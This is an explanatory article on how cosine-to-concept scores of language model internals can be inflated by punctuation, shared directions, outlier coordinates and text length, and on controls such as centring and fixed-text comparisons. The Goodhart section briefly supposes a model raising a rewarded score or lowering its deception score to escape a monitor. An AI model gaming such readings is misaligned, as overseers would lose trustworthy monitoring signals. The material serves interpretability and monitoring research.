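# How cosine-to-concept scores of language model internals can be gamed, and which controls rule it out

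## What a cosine-to-concept score measures and how it can be gamed

Researchers use a cosine-to-concept score to estimate how strongly a language model represents a concept, such as bread or deception, at a given point in its processing. The score is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, or vectors, one taken from inside the model and one meant to represent the concept. Researchers use these scores to study whether models can observe their own states, to monitor models, and to test steering, which means adding a vector to a model's internals to change what it writes. But a score can also be high for reasons unrelated to the concept.

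In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, to copy the sentence "The bus was crowded, but I found a seat near the back" while thinking about bread, and to write nothing else. At each word and punctuation mark, they measured how closely the model's internal state aligned with a "bread" vector, and compared this with a run whose prompt never mentioned bread. Although the copied sentence doesn't mention bread, the alignment was higher at nearly every position when the prompt asked the model to think about it. Across the 20 models whose results they broke down by type of word, the increase was largest on punctuation and on determiners such as "the".

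It is surprising to find a high cosine between a model's internal state at a full stop and a vector for bread. The model may store information about bread there because it has little else to store at that position, as Kowalski and colleagues suggest. Or states at full stops may have high cosines with many vectors, including the one for bread. We need a few terms to distinguish these explanations.

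### From tokens to states and back

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the description that much interpretability work assumes. The model looks up each token in an embedding matrix, a table with one vector per vocabulary entry, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the current vector and, by a mechanism called attention, from the vectors at earlier positions, then adds the update to the current vector. The running total at one position and one layer is the hidden state, also called an activation or the residual stream at that point.

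Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. The bus sentence is about 14 tokens long, so copying it would produce about 448 hidden states, and a researcher hoping for a high cosine could search all of them.

After the last layer another matrix, the unembedding, turns the state into one score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function makes probabilities of them:

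p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_k is the logit of token k. The model then draws its next token from these probabilities or takes the likeliest one. The usual measure of how undecided it is at that point is the entropy of the distribution:

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) when four tokens share it equally. When a model is told to copy a sentence, entropy should stay near zero almost throughout, because the instruction determines every next token. This near-certainty itself affects similarity scores, in ways better discussed with the geometry.

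### Where the bread vector comes from

The usual recipe is short. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record the hidden state at the last token before the answer begins. Do the same for a pool of unrelated words, average those states, and subtract:

c_bread = h_bread − (1/|B|) Σ_{w in B} h_w

Here h is a hidden state at one chosen layer and B is the word pool. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) used this method on Anthropic's Claude models. Kowalski and colleagues reused the method and its pool of 99 words, which range from desks and jackets to laughter and justice.

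The subtraction removes what all the prompts have in common, such as being a request for a description, but leaves most of what bread shares with only a few words in the pool. The pool contains bacon, pasta, rice, cakes, flour, honey and vinegar, plus 92 words that are not food, so most of any general "food" component should remain in the bread vector. The state is also recorded at a position where the model is about to talk about bread, so the vector may be closer to being ready to talk about bread than to the idea of bread.

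In a note to the web edition of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey justifies calling it a bread vector on the grounds that adding it strongly enough to the model's states brings the word into the model's responses. The same edition acknowledges that these vectors "may carry other meanings for the model besides the one we intend".

### Cosine and projection

With ‖h‖ for the length of a vector h, the two common readings are:

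cos(h, c) = (h · c) / (‖h‖ ‖c‖)

projection of h on c = (h · c) / ‖c‖ = ‖h‖ × cos(h, c)

The cosine runs from −1 to 1 and ignores the length of both vectors. The projection keeps the length of the state.

In a two-dimensional example, the first axis is the bread direction, c = (1, 0), and the second is everything else. The state (3, 4) has length 5, projection 3 and cosine 0.6. Doubling it to (6, 8) doubles the projection to 6 but leaves the cosine at 0.6. Shrinking only the second component of the original state gives (3, 1.25), which has length 3.25. This raises the cosine to 0.92, although the bread component hasn't changed and the projection is still 3. Shrinking the other component can't raise the projection, but lengthening the state without changing its direction can, as the doubling shows.

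Cosine and projection can give different results in practice. Lindsey scored the copying task by cosine, and Kowalski and colleagues scored it by projection. In the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, an instruction not to think about the concept left the cosine above its no-instruction level. But the state vectors also became shorter, so the projection was close to its own no-instruction level. Whether the model appears to have suppressed the concept therefore depends on which measure is used.

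Researchers often average the score over all tokens of a text, which hides how much the score varies between tokens. In a hypothetical example, if the 12 words of the bus sentence each score 0.02 and its comma and full stop each score 0.30, the average is 0.06, three times the score of any word. Lindsey describes the token-by-token scores in Claude Opus 4.1 as "spiky", with no obvious pattern to where the spikes fall.

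### What counts as the model's output state

Some scores are meant to measure what the model is about to say or has already said, and "output" can mean quite different things here.

The unembedding acts on the last-layer hidden state, and the recipe above gives a concept vector for that state directly. However, this state may be a poor place to look for content unrelated to the next word. Lindsey found that the copying-task score had returned to baseline by the final layer in Claude Opus 4.1, but was still above baseline there in the older Claude 3 models.

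A different choice is the average of all token embeddings, weighted by the probability of each token coming next:

ẽ = Σ_k p_k e(k)

where e(k) is the embedding of token k. If the model gives "crowded" a probability of 0.7 and "late" 0.3, then ẽ lies seven tenths of the way from the "late" vector to the "crowded" one. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, feed this mixture back into a model in place of a single chosen token. They also point out a trap. In models above about 7 billion parameters, the embedding and the unembedding are typically separate matrices, and hidden states and token embeddings lie in different spaces. Take a bread vector made from hidden states and compute its cosine with ẽ in such a model: some number will come out, with no clear meaning. The concept vector has to come from token embeddings too.

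The mixture is also confined to the convex hull of the token embeddings, which means it is always a weighted average of them. *SofT-GRPO* (2025), a method for training models to reason with such mixtures, states this explicitly. When the model is nearly certain of one token, the mixture is practically that token's embedding, so its cosine to bread is nearly the same in every context.

Finally, a separate encoder model can compute an embedding from the finished text, without using the first model's internals. If two runs produce the same sentence, the encoder returns the same vector for both, so the bus sentence scores the same with or without the bread instruction. This score changes only when the words change, whereas hidden-state cosine can change while the words stay fixed, which shows that the internals changed. Evidence about one kind of similarity therefore needs a further argument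 before it supports a claim about the other.

### Goodhart's law, applied to a cosine

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody puts pressure on it to control something. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this effect, using G for the goal somebody cares about and M for the metric they can read. Here, G is how strongly the model represents bread, and M is the cosine.

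Regressional Goodhart is selection on noise. If M is G plus an error, selecting the highest M favors large errors as well as large values of G. If a concept is absent and a researcher reads 20 layers whose scores are independent standard normal noise, the best layer will score, on average, almost 1.9 standard deviations above zero. Real layers are correlated, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it. Kowalski and colleagues use the best layer to measure how far a concept rises on command, and they warn that the result is positive "even for a null curve". This hardly matters for GLM 4.6V, which scores 16.06 standard deviations of the baseline, but it could explain GPT-OSS 120B's score of 0.74.

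How much harm the noise does depends on its tails. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same equation and finds that normally distributed noise does only mild harm. If the noise has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, M and G are negatively correlated among the top values of M, so pushing M higher tends to lower G. A cosine can't have a power-law tail because it can't exceed 1, but a projection has no upper limit, and a few positions with extremely long state vectors could give it such a tail.

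In extremal Goodhart, a relationship fails outside the range where anyone checked it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low above its design speed. A bread vector might separate ordinary sentences about baking from those about buses quite well, but a search over all strings for the highest score might still end in a run of newlines. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares extremal Goodhart to extrapolation and regressional Goodhart to interpolation. The extremal failure is harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply as the optimisation gets stronger.

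Causal Goodhart requires somebody to intervene in the system, not just choose among the states it produces. The bluntest form is metric manipulation, as when a teacher alters the grades, which changes M but not what students have learned. Steering followed by scoring can amount to the same thing. Adding α times the unit-length bread vector to a state raises the projection at that layer by exactly α, whatever the model then does with it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a subtler example involving models that grade answers. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length then makes answers longer without making them better. Similarly, if texts about baking happened to have short sentences, full stops would correlate with bread, but adding full stops to a text would not make it more about bread.

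Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent with goals of its own. One form is the cobra effect, named after the story of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. When someone rewards M, the agent finds a cause of M that nobody was monitoring. For example, a model rewarded for its cosine to bread might raise the score by using full stops. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that shows every step from reward to punctuation to score. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set adversarial effects aside on the grounds that the models involved were too weak to produce them. Models now have some of the means, since most of the 25 that Kowalski and colleagues tested can shift their own readings on request. It would be a further step for a model to do this unasked, for a goal of its own.

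The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* criticizes the taxonomy's "adversarial" category as too broad to be very useful and doubts that Goodhart's original law was about anything "regressional". Both complaints have some force here. A model that raises its bread score for a reward and a model that lowers its deception score to escape a monitor would both count as adversarial, though they need different checks. And a researcher who picks the layer with the highest score is selecting from existing results, not applying pressure for control in Goodhart's sense.

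### Artefacts and exploits

A coarser division, into artefacts and exploits, is more useful in practice. An artefact is a high score that nobody was looking for, while an exploit is one reached through selection or optimisation. For example, if full stops score 0.3 against the concept "bread" in any text, that score is an artefact. It becomes an exploit once selection or optimisation favours full stops because of that score, though the geometry can be identical in both cases.

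The score may be optimised by a model that acts on its own score, by a training process or by a researcher. Training that rewards the score will reinforce whatever raises it, even without any plan to game it. A researcher who tries thirty layers and six prompts and reports the best combination is also optimising the score, usually in good faith. For two of their other measures, Kowalski and colleagues read all models at the same depth, 90% of the way through the network, instead of picking a peak for each model. They chose that depth after seeing where the first measure peaked, so a little selection remains.

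To correct for an artefact, it can be enough to measure once how full stops score against unrelated concepts and subtract that score. An exploit needs a comparison chosen in the same way, such as the score for "bread" at its best layer against the score for an unrelated word at that word's best layer.

### From a high score to "the model represents bread"

Researchers usually follow a high score with a claim in ordinary words. Lindsey, whose example is aquariums rather than bread, writes that the model "maintains a strong internal representation" of the word. This claim is an inference that depends on several premises.

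1. The vector stands for bread, and not for food or for being about to describe something. Successful steering counts in favour. But steering tests what a large added vector does, whereas the score reads whatever alignment arises by itself.
2. The same states score lower against unrelated concepts. Lindsey plots a band of such scores for comparison. Without one it is hard to know what to make of a cosine of 0.1. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size, which makes 0.1 look huge, but a model's states are not random directions and tend to share a common one (anisotropy).
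3. The score is high because there is more bread in the state, and not because there is less of everything else.
4. The average reflects the text as a whole and does not hang on a few trivial tokens, such as full stops or "the".
5. Nobody chose the layer, the tokens, the prompt or the text for its score, or else the comparison scores went through the same choosing.
6. Later parts of the model use what the score picks up. A bare claim that the information is present can do without this premise. A claim about what the model is thinking, or will do, probably cannot.

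Even when all of these hold, saying that a state "represents" a concept may mean little. Lindsey guesses that, in the copying task, some attention heads, the components that fetch information from earlier positions, attend to the prompt fairly indiscriminately and copy the word to every later token. If so, the word is in the state and the high score is correct, but finding out whether the instruction made any difference still requires comparing "think about aquariums" with "don't think about aquariums".

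## The geometry that lets punctuation and filler score high

A full stop can score higher against a bread vector than the word "bread" does, even if the full stop's state holds nothing about bread. Several facts about vectors and next-token probabilities make this possible. Some are algebra and hold for any model, and researchers have measured others in particular models and layers. A few of the links needed to explain the failure fully are still conjecture.

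### A direction that all states share

Take three invented vectors, each of length 1:

- the bread concept, (0.9, 0.436, 0)
- the state at the word "bread", (0.5, 0.866, 0)
- the state at a full stop, (0.99, 0, 0.141)

Only the second number relates to bread, and it is zero at the full stop. The first number is large because it is large for every state in this small model, whatever the text is about. The full stop's cosine with the concept is 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.89, which is higher than the word "bread" scores, at 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.436 × 0.866 = 0.83.

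Now suppose the average of all the model's states is (0.8, 0, 0). Centring subtracts this average from all three vectors, leaving (0.1, 0.436, 0), (−0.3, 0.866, 0) and (0.19, 0, 0.141). "Bread" then scores 0.85 and the full stop 0.18.

The general version takes one line. Write a state as h = μ + δ, where μ is the average state and δ is whatever this state adds to it. Then

cos(h, c) = (μ · c + δ · c) / (‖h‖ ‖c‖)

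The term μ · c is the same for every state. If it is large, everything scores high, and a state close to μ (one with a small δ) scores close to cos(μ, c). This follows from algebra, but the evidence is mixed on whether full stops and filler words have a small δ.

The example also depends on how the researcher built the concept vector. The recipe with 99 comparison words already subtracts an average, which removes much of the shared part. If we centre only the concept and not the states, "bread" scores 0.96 and the full stop 0.22, so the order is right. The failure is therefore worst for concept vectors that are plain averages or single token embeddings. A difference vector can still keep some of the shared direction, which can raise or lower every score, because the average over the comparison words comes from one position in one kind of prompt and may not match the average over ordinary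 text.

### How much real models share

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) averaged the cosines between the states of randomly sampled words from different sentences in each of three language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. This average is the usual measure of anisotropy, and it would be 0 if states pointed evenly in all directions. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in the last layer.

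Newer models also have this geometry. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found average cosines above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several Qwen models.

 The baseline varies a good deal between models, so a raw cosine of 0.5 can be high in one and below average in another.

*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports both the random-pair cosine and the ratio of the average state's length to the average length of the states. When all states have the same length, the random-pair cosine is the square of this ratio. The invented model above has states of length 1 and an average state of length 0.8, so its random-pair cosine is 0.64, which is about what Ethayarajh found in the middle layers of GPT-2.

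The vectors in a model's embedding and unembedding tables can also share a direction. The forum post *Mech Interp Puzzle 1* reports an average cosine between token embeddings of above 0.9 in the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo and about 0.3 in GPT-2 Small. It attributes the GPT-Neo result to a very long average embedding, with which a typical token has a cosine of about 0.95. More generally, it points out that cosine depends on where zero is, and that a model's zero vector may not mean anything. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that unembedding vectors have an average cosine of 0.518 with their own mean.

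An average cosine describes only part of the geometry. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) contrasts it with IsoScore, which measures how evenly a set of states uses the available dimensions. Shifting every state by the same vector changes the average cosine but not IsoScore. A set of states can therefore have an average cosine of zero and still vary almost entirely along two or three directions.

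### A few coordinates can decide the cosine

A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so we can measure how much each coordinate contributes. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) did this in *All Bark and No Bite* for BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, whose states have 768 coordinates each. In GPT-2's last layer, three coordinates contributed about 97% of the average cosine between random tokens. In two late layers of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed over 99%.

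These "rogue dimensions", as Timkey and van Schijndel call them, also determine which pairs of tokens have high cosine similarity. After they removed one coordinate from XLNet's last layer, the new cosines explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones. In all four models, rogue dimensions were highly sensitive to the full stop, to the first position in the text, or to both. This is direct evidence that full stops have an unusual place in the geometry, but it comes from small, old models. It also concerns cosines between two states, whereas a concept score compares a state with a fixed vector.

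How much this matters in a newer model seems to depend on the text. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) standardised the states of LLaMA2 by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This barely changed the order of the cosines on natural English sentences (a rank correlation of 0.96), but changed it more on a set of neutral English sentences (0.65).

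Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, studied eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and found at most a few dozen last-layer coordinates in each that are extreme for most inputs. When they set every other coordinate to zero, most of the models could predict little besides very common tokens. Pythia-12B mostly produced "the" and "a", and Llama-8B produced "in", commas and opening brackets. So near the output, part of what states share is a push towards frequent tokens. This might place states that come just before a comma or a "the" further along the shared direction, which would raise their scores against any concept vector that contains some of that direction, though this is conjecture.

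### Full stops whose states barely change

Some models go further and give certain tokens almost the same state in every text. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found two coordinates in LLaMA2-7B that average about 2,557 and −1,507, while a typical coordinate has a size of about 0.2. These values appear at the first token of a text and at its first full stop or newline, and they hardly vary between texts. In LLaMA2-13B, only the first token has them. In Mixtral-8x7B, they also occur at other delimiters and at words such as "and" and "of". *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Mistral-7B has them at the first full stop unless the text begins with the model's special start marker.

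*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the values to one or two early blocks of the network, which add them. A few blocks near the end cancel them by adding the opposite values. In the blocks between, the affected tokens have cosines close to 1 with each other.

For LLaMA2-7B we can work out what this does to a concept score. The two large numbers make up nearly all of the state's length, so for a concept vector of length 1 the cosine is about

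0.86 × c₁ − 0.51 × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the concept vector's entries at those two coordinates. The rest of the concept vector has almost no influence, and neither does the text. This makes the score constant, which is different from making it high. A random vector of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions has entries of about 0.016, so most concepts would score near zero at these tokens.

Averaging over all the tokens of a text can leave the larger coordinate in a concept vector if the two sets of texts differ in length. Suppose a researcher averages states over 20-token texts about bread and subtracts the same average for other, 25-token texts. Every text has two of the affected tokens, so the larger coordinate averages about 256 in the bread texts and 205 in the others. The difference of 51 would probably outweigh everything else in the vector, and the first full stop of any text could then score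 close to 1 for "bread". Recording the state at a single ordinary token avoids this.

Massive values are a poor explanation for the concentration on punctuation that Kowalski and colleagues measured. In models like LLaMA2-7B, only the first full stop has them, and that full stop is usually in the prompt, so the ones the model writes usually don't have them.

### Frequent words

In BERT, the evidence points against the explanation that full stops and "the" score high simply because they are so common that their states resemble everything.

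*Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) compared BERT's cosines with human judgements. In one test, people decided whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and the researchers predicted the answer by checking whether the cosine between the word's two states passed a threshold. In the tenth of examples with the most frequent words, people judged 54% to have the same meaning, but only 25% had a cosine above the threshold. Cosine still fell as word frequency rose after the researchers controlled for how many senses a word has.

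They suggest this happens because the states of a frequent word spread over a larger region. For each of 39,621 words, they measured the radius of the smallest ball that contains the states from ten occurrences. The radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. They also argue that, in two dimensions, a larger ball should lead to lower cosines. It covers a wider range of angles as seen from the origin, so a smaller share of its points lies within a given angle of some other vector. They don't extend the argument to BERT's 768 dimensions.

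Ethayarajh had similarly found that "the", "of" and "to" are among the words whose states depend most on context. For word vectors that ignore context, *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) describes different effects, in which some words have high cosines with many others and some pairs look similar mainly because they are about equally frequent. The survey *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022) reports that discounting a word vector's length by the word's frequency corrects cosine's underestimate of similarity for common words.

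So frequency alone doesn't predict a high score. States at "the" vary a lot with context, so they can carry information about an instruction, which favours a more innocent explanation of the bus sentence.

### Near-certainty with a weighted average of embeddings

If the model gives one token k a probability of 1 − ε, the weighted average ẽ of the token embeddings becomes

ẽ = (1 − ε) e(k) + ε r

where r is the weighted average of all the other embeddings. As ε goes to zero, the score goes to cos(e(k), c). Anyone can compute that number from the embedding table and the concept vector before the model has read a word of the text.

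If the embeddings have similar lengths and ε is 0.01, ẽ points at most about 0.6 degrees away from e(k), and the score is within about 0.01 of the table's value. If a model copies the bus sentence with 99% certainty at every token, an instruction to think about bread can therefore barely change this score.

When a model is certain of one token, the score depends on that token's entry in the table, whether that entry is high or low. If the two invented states from the first example are token embeddings, a model that is certain of the full stop scores 0.89. A model that gives the full stop and "bread" a probability of one half each scores 0.99, more than either token alone, because averaging the embeddings cancels some of what is peculiar to each and keeps what they share with the concept. A search for high scores could therefore find a context that makes the model certain of a token with a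 high table entry, or one that leaves it undecided between tokens.

### Near-certainty with the last hidden state

The last hidden state is not a weighted average of anything in a table, so it needs a different argument. Leaving normalisation aside for a moment, let u_k be the unembedding vector of token k. The odds between two tokens are

p_k / p_j = exp(z_k − z_j), with z_k − z_j = (u_k − u_j) · h

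Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A near-certain prediction therefore implies that one logit is far above the others, but it does not determine the rest of the state.

Suppose the top token's logit is 12 higher than a rival's, which makes the top token about 163,000 times more likely. If we move the state a distance a along the bread direction, and each unit raises the rival's logit by 0.5 relative to the top token's, the top token stays ahead as long as 0.5a is less than 12, or a is less than 24. It also has to stay ahead of every other rival, so the rival that would overtake it first sets the limit on a. For a bread vector, that rival may well be the word "bread", since adding enough of the vector makes models say it.

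Models in the Llama family, however, apply a final normalisation that rescales the last state to a fixed length before the unembedding acts on it (Sun et al., 2026). For states of 4,096 numbers, that length is 64 (the square root of 4,096), leaving aside a learned scale that the unembedding can absorb. A push can then only turn the state, not lengthen it, so any share of the fixed length that goes to the bread direction is lost to the components that supported the top token.

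Assume a state of length 64 that starts with a cosine of zero to the bread vector. The margins after normalisation are:

| Size of push | Cosine with bread | Margin if the push helps the rival by 0.5 per unit | Margin if the push has no effect on the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 14 | 0.21 | 4.9 | 11.7 |
| 24 | 0.35 | 0 | 11.2 |
| 64 | 0.71 | the rival has overtaken | 8.5 |
| 140 | 0.91 | the rival has overtaken | 5.0 |

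Normalisation shrinks the margins but doesn't change the point where the rival overtakes, because rescaling a state keeps its logits in the same order. For a direction that favours no token over another, the margin at cosine s is 12 × √(1 − s²), so it falls by only 13% at a cosine of 0.5 but by 86% at 0.99.

This shows that a high score can occur alongside a confident prediction, but not that it does in a trained model. The closest measurement is by Timkey and van Schijndel, who set single coordinates to zero and recorded how much the predictions changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated the cosine had very little effect on the predictions. Macocco and colleagues found a much larger effect in some newer models. Setting the outlier coordinates to zero cut the next-word accuracy of Qwen-14B from 49.9% to 32.2%, although for Gemma-9B it fell only from 48.4%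 to 48.0%. Earlier layers are freer to contain components that don't affect the prediction, because later layers can cancel them, as happens with the massive values.

There is also an argument that contexts with the same certain prediction should have similar last states. Call a state's margin its lead over the closest rival, and let m_max be the largest margin that any state of the fixed length can reach for a given token. Take two states that both have a margin of at least m, with an angle θ between them. The state halfway between them also has a margin of at least m, but it is shorter, by a factor of cos(θ/2). Stretching it back to full length raises its margin to at least m / cos(θ/2), which can't exceed m_max. It follows that

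cos θ ≥ 2 (m / m_max)² − 1

If both states reach 95% of the largest possible margin, the cosine between them is at least 0.8. At 90% the lower bound is 0.62, and at 70% it is slightly below zero, so it is of little use.

Close to the ceiling, then, all contexts that predict a full stop have nearly the same state and nearly the same bread score, much as with the embedding table. Further below the ceiling, the states and scores can differ more between contexts. These two effects trade off against each other, and which one dominates at a predictable full stop is an empirical question. It is still a conjecture that trained models work close to the ceiling there.

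### Probabilities don't fix the cosines between token vectors

A researcher could also take the unembedding vector of the word "bread" as the concept vector and score a full stop's unembedding vector against it. That score need not reflect how the model uses the two tokens, as Nielsen (2026) proves in the working paper *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*.

The theorem concerns softmax classifiers, in which p(y | x) is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). Here f(x) is the input's vector and g(y) is the label's vector, which in a language model is a token's unembedding vector. For any two labels with different vectors, Nielsen shows how to build two other models that give the same probabilities for every input, one in which the cosine between the two label vectors is 1 and one in which it is −1.

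The construction adds one vector v to every label vector. This adds the same amount, f(x) · v, to every logit, so the softmax output doesn't change. In Nielsen's example, the labels are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), with a cosine of 0.8. Subtracting (0.75, 0.75) turns them into (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25), which point in opposite directions. Another choice of v gives (−0.25, 0.25) and (−0.75, 0.75), which point the same way.

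Centring the label vectors removes the freedom to shift them all by the same amount, since subtracting the mean cancels the shift, but the cosine still isn't a guide to the probabilities. Nielsen gives a centred example with five labels, including (−0.9, 0.3), (−0.9, −0.3) and (−1, 0). The first two have a cosine of 0.8, but they can never tie for the highest probability on their own, because whenever they are equally probable, (−1, 0) or another label is at least as probable. Yet (−0.9, 0.3) can tie for the highest probability with (1.4, 1), although their cosine is about −0.6. The same problem occurs in another example where all the label vectors have length 1.

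The theorem shows that certain models could exist, but not that training produces them. It also assumes that the label vectors can move freely. In a language model that uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, shifting the label vectors would also change the inputs, and something else would have to compensate. Nielsen states explicitly that the result doesn't cover cosines between input vectors, because shifting those does change the probabilities. It therefore doesn't cover a bread vector made from hidden states and compared with hidden states.

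### Averaging over a text

Researchers can give a whole text one score by averaging its states and then taking a cosine. Mitra and Kumar (2026) show in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* that this score depends on the text's length.

They treat each token's state as a shared vector μ plus independent noise of size σ in each of d dimensions. Averaging n states keeps μ intact and shrinks the noise by a factor of √n. For two unrelated texts with n₁ and n₂ tokens, their proposition gives an expected cosine of approximately

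1 / ( √(1 + ρ/n₁) × √(1 + ρ/n₂) ), with ρ = σ²d / ‖μ‖²

This cosine rises as either text gets longer. Mitra and Kumar tested the formula on random vectors with 4,096 dimensions, σ = 1 and a shared vector of norm 10, so ρ is about 41. The formula gives 0.02 for two single tokens and 0.71 for two texts of 100 tokens, even though the vectors contain only the shared vector and noise.

The same reasoning applies to a fixed concept vector. If the concept has a cosine of κ with μ, an average over n tokens unrelated to bread should score about κ / √(1 + ρ/n). With κ = 0.2 and ρ = 41, one token scores 0.03 and a hundred tokens score 0.17. Padding a text with filler would raise its score even if no filler token had any particular link to the concept. If κ is negative, padding lowers the score instead.

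If a researcher takes the cosine at each token before averaging rather than after, the expected score in this model doesn't depend on length. Filler can then raise the average only if it scores higher than the other tokens.

Earlier work had claimed that code models represent other programming languages in a Python-like way. Mitra and Kumar examined this claim using 164 programming problems with solutions in four languages. In four code models, the ratio of the solutions' lengths alone explained between 52% and 75% of the variance in closeness to Python. In Mistral-7B, the ratio of sentence lengths explained 23% of the variance in cosine between English and French sentences, and 33% for English and German. Both figures fell below 1% with centered kernel alignment, a similarity measure that compares whole sets of token states without averaging them first. In CodeLlama-7B, switching to this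 measure reduced the explained variance by 83% and reversed the sign of the length effect.

The correlation is strong, but parts of Mitra and Kumar's explanation are questionable. They treat ρ as a measure of anisotropy, but by its definition ρ falls as the shared direction grows. The length effect should be largest when the shared direction has intermediate strength, because the cosine is close to 1 at any length when that direction is very strong and stays near 0 when there is none. They also write that Python looks closer because its solutions are shorter, but under their formula shorter texts have lower cosines. The formula also assumes that tokens are independent, which isn't true of real text.

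### What centring repairs

Subtracting the average state μ (centring) removes the shared offset that put the full stop ahead of "bread". It should also remove most of the length effect, because that effect depends on μ. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), centring reduced the average cosine between cluster centres of Pythia-160M's states from 0.362 to 0.002.

That drop in average cosine to near zero after centring is weak evidence that the remaining geometry is sound. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that if K vectors have equal lengths after their own mean is subtracted, their average pairwise cosine is exactly −1/(K − 1), whatever the model has learned. For a thousand vectors, this is about −0.001.

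Subtracting the mean doesn't fully remove the shared-direction problem. Timkey and van Schijndel found that it brought cosines closer to human similarity judgements in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where a few coordinates still varied far more than the rest. Standardising the coordinates worked better there. Rare massive values are harder to remove. If a coordinate is 2,557 at two tokens in a text of 4,096 tokens and near zero at the others, its mean is only about 1.2, so subtracting the mean barely changes those two values.

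Centring doesn't solve the two problems that come from near-certainty. The score of a near-certain token is still an entry in the centred embedding table. The slack in the last hidden state also remains, because it depends on the margins between logits, and subtracting a constant before computing a cosine doesn't change how the model makes its predictions. For cosines between unembedding vectors, centring determines the zero point, but Nielsen's counterexamples still hold.

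In the invented example, the full stop still scores 0.18 after centring, although it contains nothing about bread. If full stops have much the same state everywhere, they will score about 0.18 in every text. Subtracting the average over full stops, instead of the average over all tokens, can remove that score.

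## Experiments that fix the text and tell the model what to think about

If a model copies a sentence twice, once under an instruction to think about bread and once without it, both copies contain the same full stops. Any score that full stops get regardless of the text is therefore the same in both copies, so a difference in score must come from the model's internal states. In several experiments that use this comparison, the instruction raises the concept's score, but the size of the rise varies, and so do the explanations for why it is largest at tokens such as full stops and "the".

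### Lindsey's copying task

Lindsey told nine Claude models to write a given sentence and nothing else while thinking about an unrelated word. In the control condition, Lindsey told them not to think about the word. The 50 words included aquariums, volcanoes, secrecy and milk, and a typical sentence was "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly."

The score was the cosine between the hidden state at each token of the copy and the word's concept vector. Lindsey also scored the same states against vectors for about 100 other words that the prompt didn't name, such as zebras, glue and wisdom. These scores form a null band, the range for unrelated concepts. This is a sensible baseline for models whose states share a direction, because a state that scores high against every concept will also score high against the unrelated ones.

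In every model, the average score over the sentence was above baseline with "think about", and higher than with "don't think about". In most models, it was above baseline even with "don't think about". The gap between the two instructions usually appeared in the second half of the network and shrank towards the final layers. Older and less capable models tended to have a larger gap.

Both prompts contain the word, so its presence alone can't explain the gap. Lindsey also tried promising the model a reward or a punishment if it thought about the word, which worked about as well as a direct instruction. But the gap was much weaker or absent when the prompt only asserted or denied that aquariums exist, or when the reward or punishment depended on the user thinking about aquariums while the model wrote. That last prompt is nearly the same as the successful one, with "I" in place of "you", so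 mentioning rewards isn't enough to produce the gap either.

A model could produce these results without observing its own states. Lindsey suggests that the instruction may mark certain tokens as worth attending to, which makes attention heads fetch the word more strongly while the model writes. This mechanism may have developed for requests to talk about a topic, and the copying task may reuse it.

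### Fourteen open-weight models

In July 2026, researchers repeated the task on 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. They put the sentence into the model's reply (a prefill) instead of letting the model write it, and recorded the hidden states at its tokens. This keeps the text identical in every condition, and no trial is lost to a copying error.

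The null band was a 95% interval of cosines with vectors for unrelated concepts, such as umbrella and kaleidoscope. In all 14 models, the score rose above the baseline when the model was told to "think about" the concept. When it was told "don't think about", the score was close to the baseline and often slightly positive.

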